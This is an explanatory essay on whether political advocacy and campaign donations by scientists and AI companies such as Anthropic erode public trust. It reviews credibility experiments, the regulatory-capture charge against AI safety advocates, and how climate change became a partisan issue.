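Scientists can also call for a law without endorsing a candidate. In summer 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. One of the researchers explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that Wilson discussed policy options, urged people to act or made a specific recommendation, depending on the version of the post. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, he lost credibility only when he took a position on building new nuclear power plants.

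*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) reports a follow-up by members of the same team, with 2,453 participants in late 2015. Each read a *USA Today* opinion piece attributed to Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version he only described the danger. In another he added a mild proposal, such as a law requiring signs about hand washing in restaurants, and in a third he made a more controversial one, such as a law requiring every American to get a flu shot each year. Participants then rated his credibility on an eight-point scale.

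Wilson's credibility fell by 0.38 points when he proposed compulsory flu shots. When he wrote about severe weather, both proposals made him more credible, by 0.26 points for the controversial one and 0.28 for the mild one. On climate change, the mild proposal raised his credibility by 0.29 points, and the controversial one made essentially no difference. Part of the effect came from readers' beliefs about his motives, especially whether he wanted to serve the public or persuade it. The rating scale had eight buttons but labels from 1 to 7, and Beall and colleagues' *Correction* (2019) fixed data errors that had changed several figures but none of the main conclusions.

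People might also accept a scientist's findings but resent being told what to do about them. Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, tested this in a randomised trial of 1,526 American adults in September 2022. Everyone saw a social media post about a study that found face masks could reduce the spread of COVID-19. For half, the post also included the study's recommendation that everyone in the US start wearing masks immediately.

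Agley and colleagues had predicted that the recommendation would reduce trust, but concluded that they were wrong. Average trust in science was 3.72 out of 5 in both groups. Ratings of the scientist's credibility were 4.96 out of 7 with the recommendation and 4.87 without it, a difference well within the range of chance. On one of the five measures, whether people would trust information from the post's author, the recommendation seemed to raise ratings among liberals and lower them among conservatives. With five measures, one result of that strength could easily be luck. Participants' politics affected ratings far more than the wording did, since conservatives gave lower ratings on every measure whichever post they saw.

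A single post about masks in 2022 may have been too little, too late to change anyone's opinion of scientists. But taken with Kotcher's and Beall's results, the trial suggests that an AI researcher can usually follow a warning with a call for specific government action without losing much trust.

### Is a candidate different from a policy?

Zhang explains the difference between his results and Kotcher's with a scale that Simon Donner, a climate scientist, proposed for scientists' public statements. At one end, scientists report findings. Further along, they recommend a policy, and near the far end they urge people to use particular political tactics to get it. Donner predicted that the risk to scientists' credibility would grow along the scale. Telling people how to vote is near the far end, and funding a campaign probably is too.

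This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. Zhang studied a famous journal and Kotcher studied a fictional scientist, Dr Wilson, on different subjects and seven years apart. Their results are also more similar than their headline findings imply. Averaged across both camps in Zhang's sample, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by about 0.27 standard deviations. Dr Wilson's call for compulsory flu shots lowered his credibility by about the same amount. The two measures aren't identical, but it seems that advocating an unpopular policy can damage an expert's credibility about as much as an endorsement does.

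The political acts that reduce trust in experts are ones that a large part of the audience opposes. An endorsement in a presidential race nearly always meets with such opposition, because close to half the country supports the other candidate. Endorsing a policy does so only if people already dislike the policy, as many disliked compulsory vaccination. On this reading, a call for AI safety testing does little damage to trust as long as neither party's voters see it as an attack on them. A donation to defeat a particular senator greatly reduces trust among that senator's supporters from the first day, and a donation that helps candidates in both parties falls somewhere in between.

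Officials may be less forgiving than survey participants. Pielke recounts asking Frank Press, president of the National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, why the Academy never studied Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile defence system. Press replied that about 60 percent of its members had signed a petition against the plan, so politicians would have dismissed even a balanced report. The petition opposed a policy and named no candidate, yet in Press's view the whole Academy lost its neutrality because of it. This is one man's memory of events two decades earlier, and we cannot know how Congress would have received such a report. Still, his account is probably a concern for anyone who hopes a government will commission neutral advice on AI risk from a body with many members who have signed petitions or donated to campaigns.

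### Scientists who post about politics

Social media posts are public, as donations are, and far more people see them. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that 44 percent of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter had taken a side on at least one of five political issues between 2016 and 2022. They also showed 1,704 Americans profiles of fictional scientists. Each profile included a Twitter biography and a real tweet that together made the scientist look strongly or moderately Democratic, strongly or moderately Republican, or neutral. The researchers randomly varied the scientist's gender, field, seniority and university as well.

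The table compares each scientist's credibility with that of a neutral one.

| Scientist's politics | All participants | Democratic participants | Republican participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Neutral scientists were rated highest overall, and ratings fell further for scientists with stronger views. The drop came mostly from people in the other party. Unlike *Nature*'s endorsement, though, strong views could also hurt a scientist's ratings within his own party, as they did when Republicans rated strongly Republican scientists. A second sample of 2,000 people produced the same main results. In *Public perception of scientists*, another experiment with randomly varied profiles, participants chose scientists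 for a local advisory role. They also preferred neutral scientists overall, although both Democrats and Republicans tended to like scientists who shared their party. They favoured scientists at universities over those in industry, so Anthropic's researchers would be at a disadvantage even without any political donations.

Alabrese and colleagues also tested 135 journalists from several countries, since journalists decide which warnings the public hears about. They rated Republican scientists 33 percent less credible than neutral ones and were 40 percent less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. For Democratic scientists, the penalties were only 5 and 2 percent and could have been due to chance. The sample contained many liberals, and conservative journalists were about as biased in the other direction. If these results hold for political reporters in Washington, a researcher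 known for funding Republicans might lose coverage that a funder of Democrats would keep.

A scientist can lose credibility without revealing any party loyalty. In a further test, Alabrese and colleagues showed participants economists who shared research on politically charged subjects. Republicans found these economists less credible when the research clashed with Republican views, and less credible still when the economist's profile leaned left. This limits what people who warn about AI can gain by staying out of elections. If AI risk becomes a party issue for other reasons, a researcher who has never donated will still lose some credibility by publishing.

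The 128 scientists surveyed for the working paper expected a larger penalty for political posts than the experiments showed. AI researchers who are thinking about donating may similarly overestimate the penalty. But these experiments measured first impressions of strangers, and repeated reminders of a political act could do more harm.

A Twitter biography full of party slogans also reveals more about someone's loyalties than a gift to a single-issue super PAC. Someone who hears that a computer scientist supported a Republican who wants AI safety testing might reasonably conclude that the scientist cares about AI safety testing. I can't reliably estimate the size of this difference without an experiment.

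### What scientists' donations show

Kaurov, Cologna and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science*, studied actual donations by searching FEC records for university employees and matching professors' names to a database of scientific publications. Between 1984 and 2000, about 40 percent of the money university employees donated went to Republicans. By 2021, that share had fallen below 10 percent. In the later years, Republicans received about 5 percent of the money professors donated and about 2 percent of the money Ivy League professors donated.

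The same thing happened in the energy industry, which had long leaned conservative. Scientists and engineers at ten large energy companies gave half their donations to Republicans in 2008–2012 and about a tenth in 2018–2020. Executives at those companies remained much friendlier to Republicans, so their politics were a poor guide to those of the scientists they employed. The same may be true at AI companies, since Brockman and many of OpenAI's employees see his donations very differently.

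Kaurov and colleagues found about 100,000 professors who had donated since 2002, but could match only 28,000 of them to a single entry in the publications database. The overall pattern was the same when they analyzed only that group. But people who donate are more political than people who don't, so the records are a much less reliable guide to what the average scientist thinks than to where scientists' money goes.

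Over the same period, Republicans lost confidence in scientists. In the 1980s, they were more confident than Democrats. In 2021, 65 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans told the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, that they had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community. The timing alone does not show that scientists drove Republicans away by funding Democrats.

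Kaurov and colleagues argue that the causation mostly ran the other way. In their view, Republican leaders turned against scientific findings on climate and public health and portrayed scientists as an out-of-touch elite, and scientists responded by donating to Democrats. They point out that conservatives were complaining about liberal bias in universities in the 1950s, long before the donations shifted. They also know of no evidence that scientists' education changed over the period, whereas many studies have documented a change in the Republican Party. But they accept that the perception of scientists as opponents may have made matters worse. Between 2009 and 2014, the share of conservative Republicans who considered scientists liberal rose from 28 to 42 percent.

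In *The Strange New Politics of Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), M. Anthony Mills and Price St. Clair offer another explanation for the partisan gap in trust, which is that the parties' voters have changed. As graduates moved towards the Democrats and people without degrees towards the Republicans, they brought their existing trust or distrust of expert institutions with them. Democrats' trust in science rose by 11 percentage points between 2018 and 2021, while Republicans' fell by 10, so Republicans taking offence can't explain the whole gap. Mills and St. Clair also report that in a 2024 survey, people who called themselves extremely conservative were the most likely to have no trust in research by tech companies. Anthropic would find it hard to persuade these people with its warnings, however it spent its money.

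I doubt donation records could settle this, because so many other things changed at the same time. Under either explanation, scientists' donations are mainly a symptom of the divide. Zhang's experiment shows that a political act can also cause distrust, but only among people who hear about it. Hardly anyone looks up a chemistry professor's donations in the FEC's database, whereas conservative news outlets reported widely on the journals' endorsements. AI researchers' donations have been more like the endorsements, because reporters have gone through the filings and published the donors' names.

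### A test with AI warnings

No participant in these experiments read a warning about AI or learned that the scientist presented to them had donated to a campaign. An experiment on AI donors would have to include both.

It could begin by asking American adults which party they support and how likely they think it is that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. The researchers would then divide them at random into six groups. One group would read nothing about AI, and the other five would read the same warning from the same fictional computer scientist. What they learned about him would differ:

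- nothing political;
- that he had publicly supported a law requiring AI companies to test their systems for dangerous capabilities;
- that he had given $500,000 to a super PAC supporting Democrats who want such a law;
- that he had given $500,000 to one supporting Republicans who want it;
- that he had split the same sum equally between the two.

Everyone would then estimate the risk again. The group that read no warning would show how much estimates change without one. The loss of credibility from a donation would be how much less the warning raised estimates when it came from a donor than when it came from a non-donor.

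Comparing the groups would help explain any loss of trust. If Republicans discounted the scientist only when he funded Democrats, and Democrats only when he funded Republicans, party loyalty would be the likely cause. If both discounted him even when he split the money between the parties, they would probably be suspicious of his motives for donating at all. If supporting the law reduced trust as much as donating did, the money would not be the cause. Changing his employer from a university to an AI company in further groups would show whether people hold a donation against a company scientist more than an independent one.

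To measure spillover, the researchers could show everyone a second warning, from a scientist with no political ties, and see whether it persuaded people less after they had read about a donor. They would need about 930 people from each party in each group, or more than 11,000 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a spillover as small as the 0.13 standard deviations that Zhang found. Detecting an effect as large as the one on trust in *Nature* would take only about 22 people per group, so a small study could easily find that donors lose credibility but miss the damage to everyone else's.

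Two of Zhang's methods would be worth copying. He asked beforehand whether participants expected the political act, and he measured what they did as well as what they said. The AI version could let participants choose between a longer article by the scientist and one by somebody else. Zhang also recommended follow-up surveys, which would show whether a donation still mattered a month later, once people had partly forgotten who gave the warning.

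Because the scientist is fictional, the researchers can randomly decide whether he donated, which they couldn't honestly do with Hinton or Bengio, but nobody has spent years learning to trust him. A smaller companion study could use a real donor such as Leike and vary only whether participants are told about his donations. Some would already know, so the researchers could ask about that first and analyse those participants separately.

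## The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of AI warnings most often suspect a commercial motive. On their account, a leading AI company frightens the public, and Congress responds by requiring tests and audits that the company can easily afford but its smaller rivals can't, so the warnings protect the company from competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules that should restrain an industry serve its established firms instead. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal body that once controlled American airline routes and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier.

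### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability. He expected businesses to want costly rules removed, but some were afraid he would remove them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he compared these businesses to bootleggers, people who sell alcohol illegally. Baptists supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they shut their competitors for a day each week.

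In a 1999 follow-up, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle wrote that the Baptists make the moral case in public while the bootleggers fund the politics out of the profits they expect. He thought neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions could secure regulation alone.

A bootlegger can make a real sacrifice to comply with a regulation and still profit from it. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators restricted logging in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser limited logging on 320,000 acres to comply, but the restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, and lumber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81 percent more than a year earlier, but those profits aren't evidence about whether the owl needed protection.

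Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied the theory to AI two years before he helped fund Leading the Future. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source developers. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers hoped it would deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he wrote that those banks were much larger by 2023.

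So far, the argument is compatible with Hinton being honest and right about the danger. But Andreessen added that anyone who receives a salary or grants for spreading panic about AI is probably a bootlegger too, including people at universities and think tanks. That would disqualify most people who study AI risk for a living. The same standard would disqualify venture capitalists from advising on whether AI needs regulation. Andreessen accepted that questioning motives isn't enough. He went on to argue that software has no desires and that nobody can test predictions of extinction, and those arguments don't depend on who pays anyone.

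His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), later used the theory to justify its own political spending. It said it had built its political programme because groups that claim to protect the public often help established companies shut out start-ups.

### David Sacks's accusation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, directed the argument at one company, Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said on the *All-In* podcast in May 2025 that Anthropic tended to turn legitimate concerns into the most sensational claims it could, and that people should worry about its agenda. He agreed that a superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry, but argued that the evidence didn't justify so much alarm.

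In October 2025, replying to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. LinkedIn's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, also defended the company (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

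Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, before the midterms, when he attacked a proposal for a body that would test AI models before their release. He attributed the proposal to Amodei and Hassabis and predicted "pure regulatory capture". He called the body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that the leading AI companies slow down together, with outside evaluators working in their offices to check that they did. He gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example of such an evaluator. Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without waiting for regulation, because they set the pace. He said that if they demanded their preferred regulations first, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture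 — or an election-season psyop". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quoted his post at length.

This argument is stronger than the one about start-ups, and it doesn't depend on donations. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have no reason to slow down alone, so by doing so Anthropic would show its sincerity much more convincingly than by giving to an advocacy group. But OpenAI could then overtake it. Sacks suggested that the two companies agree not to build superintelligence, but antitrust law may forbid competitors from making such a deal. In his essay, Amodei therefore asks the government to mediate the discussions or at least enable them, though Townhall treats this request as the strongest evidence for Sacks's case.

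### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift on 12 February 2026, four months after Sacks's best-known accusation. Its announcement (2026) said AI was improving quickly while the United States had no federal framework for it. The company cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political organisations. It also denied that the policies were for its own benefit or would hold back smaller developers, so it evidently expected the capture charge.

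The announcement said the money would support public education, but didn't mention that none of it could be used to influence federal elections, a condition Transformer reported. Journalists treated the gift as campaign money from the first day. Bloomberg's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) also said that Anthropic would spend the money to back candidates, and named Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor of Tennessee, as one the group supported.

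The condition probably made little difference. Of the more than $80 million that Public First Action had announced by the end of June, at least $60 million came from other donors, and it passed less than half of that to its super PACs by the end of September. The group could therefore keep all of Anthropic's money out of elections without spending any less on them. The gift may even have allowed more election spending. Because politics can't be the group's main purpose, spending more on public education lets it spend more on campaigns.

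Reports of Anthropic's total giving seem to conflict, but the dates explain most of the difference. Axios, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported on 30 June that the company had given nothing since February. On 21 July, Anthropic announced another $20 million, which brought its total to $40 million. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had supplied half of $80 million. That amount is correct, but the share is probably too high, because Public First Action had announced the $80 million three weeks before the second gift. With that gift, the group had raised at least $100 million, of which Anthropic had supplied at most 40 percent. Half would be correct only if the June total already counted a promise of the July money.

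In July, Anthropic also said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate, a broader condition than the one Transformer had reported.

But the condition covered only those gifts. Amodei's personal $1 million went directly to a super PAC. Days before the election, Anthropic itself gave $900,000 to Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts in California, including $525,000 to the state party. A party spokeswoman said the contributions would help elect Democrats "up and down the ballot", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Benzinga's *Anthropic Spreads Its Bets Ahead of Midterms* (2026) had reported that the company split its campaign donations almost evenly between the parties.

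### What the money added

Andreessen and Sacks had both made the charge before Anthropic gave Public First Action any money, so the donations can't have created the suspicion. But critics could now put a dollar figure in their headlines and name a candidate who had benefited, whereas before 2026 they had to infer Anthropic's motives from the laws it supported.

Earle's New York Post story, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026), reported that some lawmakers considered the company's campaign a disguised power grab meant to freeze out competitors. It wrongly called Public First Action a super PAC and attributed a $10 million effort for Bores to "Anthropic-affiliated groups". Readers would have had little reason to think that Anthropic's money had not been spent on his race.

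The gifts also made Anthropic fit Yandle's theory better. It had been making the moral case for years, as his Baptists do, and now it was also funding the politics, as his bootleggers do. Yandle had noticed the same mixture in the climate debate of the late 1990s, where he wrote that bootleggers turned up in Baptist costumes.

Donation records also lead critics to add up all the spending they can find. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published a report claiming that a network of donors worried about AI had spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* says the report is largely about the political spending of Anthropic, Amodei and people associated with them, and compares it to a conspiracy theorist's board of red string. But Pixel Envy is no friendlier to Anthropic. It sees the two networks as fighting over whether OpenAI or Anthropic will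 write the rules, when the public might prefer that neither did.

Some people who want strict regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but warned readers of The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. These readers could stop trusting an advocate of AI safety and still vote for regulation.

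Some versions of the charge don't depend on electoral spending. Sacks's September post complained about Anthropic and OpenAI's duopoly, their exposure to lawsuits and METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, but didn't mention the $40 million. Townhall's case rests largely on philanthropy by early Anthropic investors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund groups that campaign for AI safety. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes capture without donations, in which lawmakers who know little about AI turn to the companies for expertise and the companies help write the rules.

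### Who would gain from the rules

We can test the charge by comparing what each rule would cost Anthropic with what the company might gain from it. The first column below lists policies that Anthropic or Public First Action supports. Neither Townhall nor Anthropic gives figures for compliance costs, so the other two columns are rough judgements.

| Policy | Cost to Anthropic | Possible gain for Anthropic |
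|---|---|---|
| Public reporting of safety tests | Staff time, embarrassing results | Small, if the rule exempts start-ups |
| Independent evaluation, with fines for unsafe practices | Fees, access to its models, penalties | Larger burden for poorer rivals |
| Government power to block a dangerous model | Delay or loss of its most valuable products | Obstacles for rivals who are catching up |
| Tighter export controls on AI chips | Little | Weaker Chinese competitors |
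| Curbs on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one | Little | Protection from cheap imitations |
| No preemption of state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards | Several sets of rules to follow | Larger burden for poorer rivals |

The claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups is the weakest part of the charge. Yandle listed stricter rules for newcomers as a sign of capture, but Anthropic wants transparency rules to apply only to companies that develop the most powerful models. California's 2025 AI safety law puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Public First helped elect Wiener, who wrote that law, to Congress. It also helped elect Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Colorado's law is a partial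 exception to the pattern of sparing smaller companies, because the version passed in 2024 covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and so affected many ordinary businesses.

A start-up that grows into a serious competitor would still have to comply. If audits cost $20 million a year, an invented figure, they would take up 0.04 percent of revenue at a company earning $50 billion and 4 percent at one earning $500 million. Investors might hesitate to fund the smaller company, although the computing power needed to build a leading model probably deters far more newcomers than the audits would.

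Townhall says the competitor most at risk is Meta, whose open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. But it also says Meta made over $60 billion in profit the previous year, while Anthropic has never had a profitable one. Meta can afford any audit that Anthropic can. The real threat to Meta would be a regulator that blocked open models, perhaps because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Such a rule could help Anthropic a great deal, and might also be justified. Whether it was justified would depend on how dangerous the models were, which we can't learn by investigating Anthropic's motives.

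Anthropic's main defence is that effective regulation means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". This is true, but Weyerhaeuser accepted restrictions too. A rule that cost Anthropic $100 million would still help its business if it delayed a rival and brought in $300 million from new customers. A regulator's power to block releases is harder to explain as self-interest, because Anthropic's own models would be among the first examined. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports that the government has already briefly shut down two of them over security concerns. A company thinking only of profit might not want to make such interventions easier.

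Anthropic also voluntarily restricted its Mythos Preview model, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, to a limited group of cyber defenders in 2026. This presumably cost it some sales, although a cynic could reply that withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is effective advertising.

Of Anthropic's policy positions, its support for chip controls and curbs on distillation is the easiest to explain commercially, because both would hold back Chinese competitors at almost no cost to the company. Anthropic presents them as ways to keep authoritarian governments from gaining the lead in AI, and many people with no financial stake in the company agree. Even so, a sceptic can infer very little about Anthropic's sincerity from its support for either.

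Townhall's best point concerns liability, a company's legal duty to pay for harm its products cause. Amodei's essay doesn't mention it. Audits cost roughly the same whether or not a model hurts anyone, whereas liability grows with the harm. Yandle similarly argued that companies preferred federal pollution standards to lawsuits because judges sometimes shut polluters down. If Anthropic campaigned for stricter liability for AI companies, including itself, the capture charge would be harder to sustain.

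Anthropic's position on state laws fits Yandle's theory less well. Yandle expected established companies to want uniform federal standards. Anthropic does want a federal framework, but it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. The donors to Leading the Future, by contrast, put a single national law first.

### The other side's interests

Defenders of safety-aligned spending often reply that the people making the charge have money at stake too. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* notes that Andreessen's firm invests in OpenAI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that he and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, and the Brockmans $50 million, mostly to Republicans. A weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could also be regulatory capture,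 if the companies it covered had shaped it.

This reply shows that a listener who discounts Anthropic's claims because of its self-interest should discount Andreessen's too. It doesn't show that Anthropic's proposals are good, and it could easily leave her distrusting everyone.

OpenAI's behaviour is a bigger problem for the charge. It could afford the same audits as Anthropic, so if strict rules protect the largest companies, OpenAI's president, Brockman, should want them. Instead, he helped pay for the campaign to defeat Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Perhaps he thought a light federal law would suit OpenAI better, or didn't believe that strict rules would protect it. The second explanation would count against Sacks. But Altman's support for Amodei's proposal in September makes OpenAI's interests harder to judge, and Townhall now counts both OpenAI and Anthropic among the likely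 winners from regulation.

Joe Lonsdale has money on both sides, as a funder of Leading the Future and an investor in Anthropic. In September 2026 he praised Anthropic's performance but warned that the rules it and OpenAI wanted could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). If he is right, those rules would raise the value of his Anthropic shares, so he seems to be arguing against his own interests. As in Wood's experiment with the mayoral candidate, that should make him more persuasive. But he also invests in other technology companies, and if strict rules would cost them more than Anthropic gained, opposing the rules would be in his financial interest.

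## How climate change became a party issue, and what campaign money had to do with it

A voter can trust Anthropic's motives and still reject its warnings if she sees AI risk as the other party's cause. People who want AI safety groups to keep out of elections often cite climate change as the precedent. They fear that election donors will tie AI warnings to one party, as environmental donors supposedly tied climate science to the Democrats. In September 1997, Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about climate change. The two parties now disagree about whether its effects have begun, although the evidence has become much stronger.

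### How the gap opened

The political psychologists Jon Krosnick, Penny Visser and Allyson Holbrook surveyed Americans just before and just after a burst of public debate about global warming, which ran from a White House conference in October 1997 to December, when governments met in Kyoto to agree a treaty on cutting emissions. They report in Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming* that the overall share of people who said the world had probably been warming hardly changed, from 77 percent before the debate to 79 percent after it.

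Within those totals, strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. The share who thought warming had been happening rose from 72 to 86 percent among strong Democrats and from 68 to 69 percent among strong Republicans. The share who expected future warming barely changed among strong Democrats and fell from 67 to 55 percent among strong Republicans. These figures are rough, because each survey had only about 700 participants and only some of them were strong partisans. But the gap grew on all four questions the article breaks down by party.

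Most of the change was among people who said they knew little or nothing about global warming. Their gap on past warming grew from 1 point to 20, compared with 9 to 11 among people who said they knew more. Few people in either group cared much about the issue. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate*, the journal version of the study, reports that 9 percent called it extremely important to them personally in the first survey and 11 percent in the second.

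McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, tracked the partisan gap in beliefs about global warming through ten annual Gallup polls. In 2001, Democrats were 11 points more likely than Republicans to say that its effects had already begun. By 2010, the difference was 41 points. The gap was wider among college graduates. Over the decade, 79 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans with a college degree said the effects had begun, compared with 59 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans without one. Republicans who said they understood global warming very well were less likely than other Republicans to think its effects had begun.

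The table also draws on Gallup's *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (2008) and two surveys from March 2026, Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* and Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change*. Each figure is the Democratic percentage minus the Republican one.

| What people said | Gap in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Warming has been happening (strong partisans only) | 4 (autumn 1997), 17 (winter 1997–98) | Resources |
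| It will seriously threaten me in my lifetime | 15 (1997), 21 (2008) | Gallup |
| Its effects have already begun | 11 (2001), 41 (2010) | McCright and Dunlap |
| Its effects have already begun | 54 (2026) | Gallup |
| Human pollution is the main cause | 20 (2001), 62 (2026) | Gallup |
| I worry about it a great deal | 34 (average 2009–16), 58 (average since 2017) | Gallup |
| The Earth is warming mostly because of human activity | 54 (2026), at least 46 in every survey since 2016 | Pew Research Center |

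Between 2001 and 2026, the partisan gap on whether the effects of climate change had begun grew by 43 points, and 30 of those points came before the spring of 2010.

### Al Gore and the party leaders

Most voters don't study climate science, so many rely on party cues, the signals from politicians about which side of an issue is theirs. Cues can also push voters away from a position. A Republican who hears a prominent Democrat call for climate action may conclude that the cause isn't for people like her.

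Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that this reaction drove much of the split. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism and used software to track which politicians appeared in climate news between 1986 and 2014. Scepticism among Republicans was strongly associated with messages from Democratic leaders, and the messages tended to come first. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online, Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more sceptical of it.

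*How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a Breakthrough Institute article for a general audience, uses Al Gore, Clinton's vice president, as its main example. His documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, when about 75 percent of Republicans had an unfavourable opinion of him. In 2007 he appeared in nearly a quarter of network television reports about climate change and more than half of those on Fox News. Republican politicians appeared less and less often, and under George W. Bush fewer than 20 percent of their messages cast doubt on the science. Republican voters therefore heard about the climate mainly from Democrats.

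The experiment is good evidence that a Democratic messenger can make Republicans less receptive to climate warnings. It is less clear how much of the partisan gap this explains, because Democratic politicians talk most about the climate when a treaty or bill is being debated, which is also when conservative commentators attack it. The share of Americans who thought the effects of warming had begun rose from 54 percent in 2001 to 61 percent in 2008, two years after the film, so any backlash was at first smaller than the gains among other people.

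*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler 2017) supports the general point about leaders without depending on Gore. The amount of news conservatives followed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. People's views on evolution presumably come from church and family, so politicians have little effect on them.

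Scientists can come to be seen as siding with one party without doing anything political themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2017) recounts a Senate speech from 2015. After James Inhofe, a Republican, brought a snowball into the chamber to mock global warming, Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, told his colleagues that they could believe "every major American scientific society" or "the Senator with the snowball". Whitehouse was right about the societies, but on Merkley and Stecula's account, a Republican watching would have learned that the societies were on Whitehouse's side.

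### Doubt that industry paid for

The better-known explanation blames a campaign by fossil-fuel companies and conservative think tanks. McCright and Dunlap date it to the early 1990s, when the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio raised the prospect of international limits on emissions. Oil and coal companies and conservative foundations funded think tanks that disputed the science, and a small group of dissenting scientists served as their experts. *Social Bases of Climate Change* (2009) cites earlier research finding that most of these dissenters benefited substantially from their ties to industry associations and think tanks. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders attacked the work of mainstream climate scientists and promoted the dissenters. Journalists who wanted to report both sides then quoted the dissenters far more than their scientific standing warranted.

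Merkley and Stecula doubt that much of this reached the public. They report in the Breakthrough Institute essay that people who denied climate change never appeared in more than 25 percent of climate articles between 1984 and 2014. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16 percent of their messages denied the science, mostly around the time of Kyoto. Stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from almost 45 percent of coverage in 1997 to about 10 percent in 2014, while the public became more divided.

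The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest. Merkley and Stecula concede that the campaign may have had an important influence on Republican officeholders, and officeholders send party cues. An oil company can therefore turn Republican voters against a carbon tax even if they never read a think-tank report, as long as the politicians they trust have read it or fear the people who paid for it.

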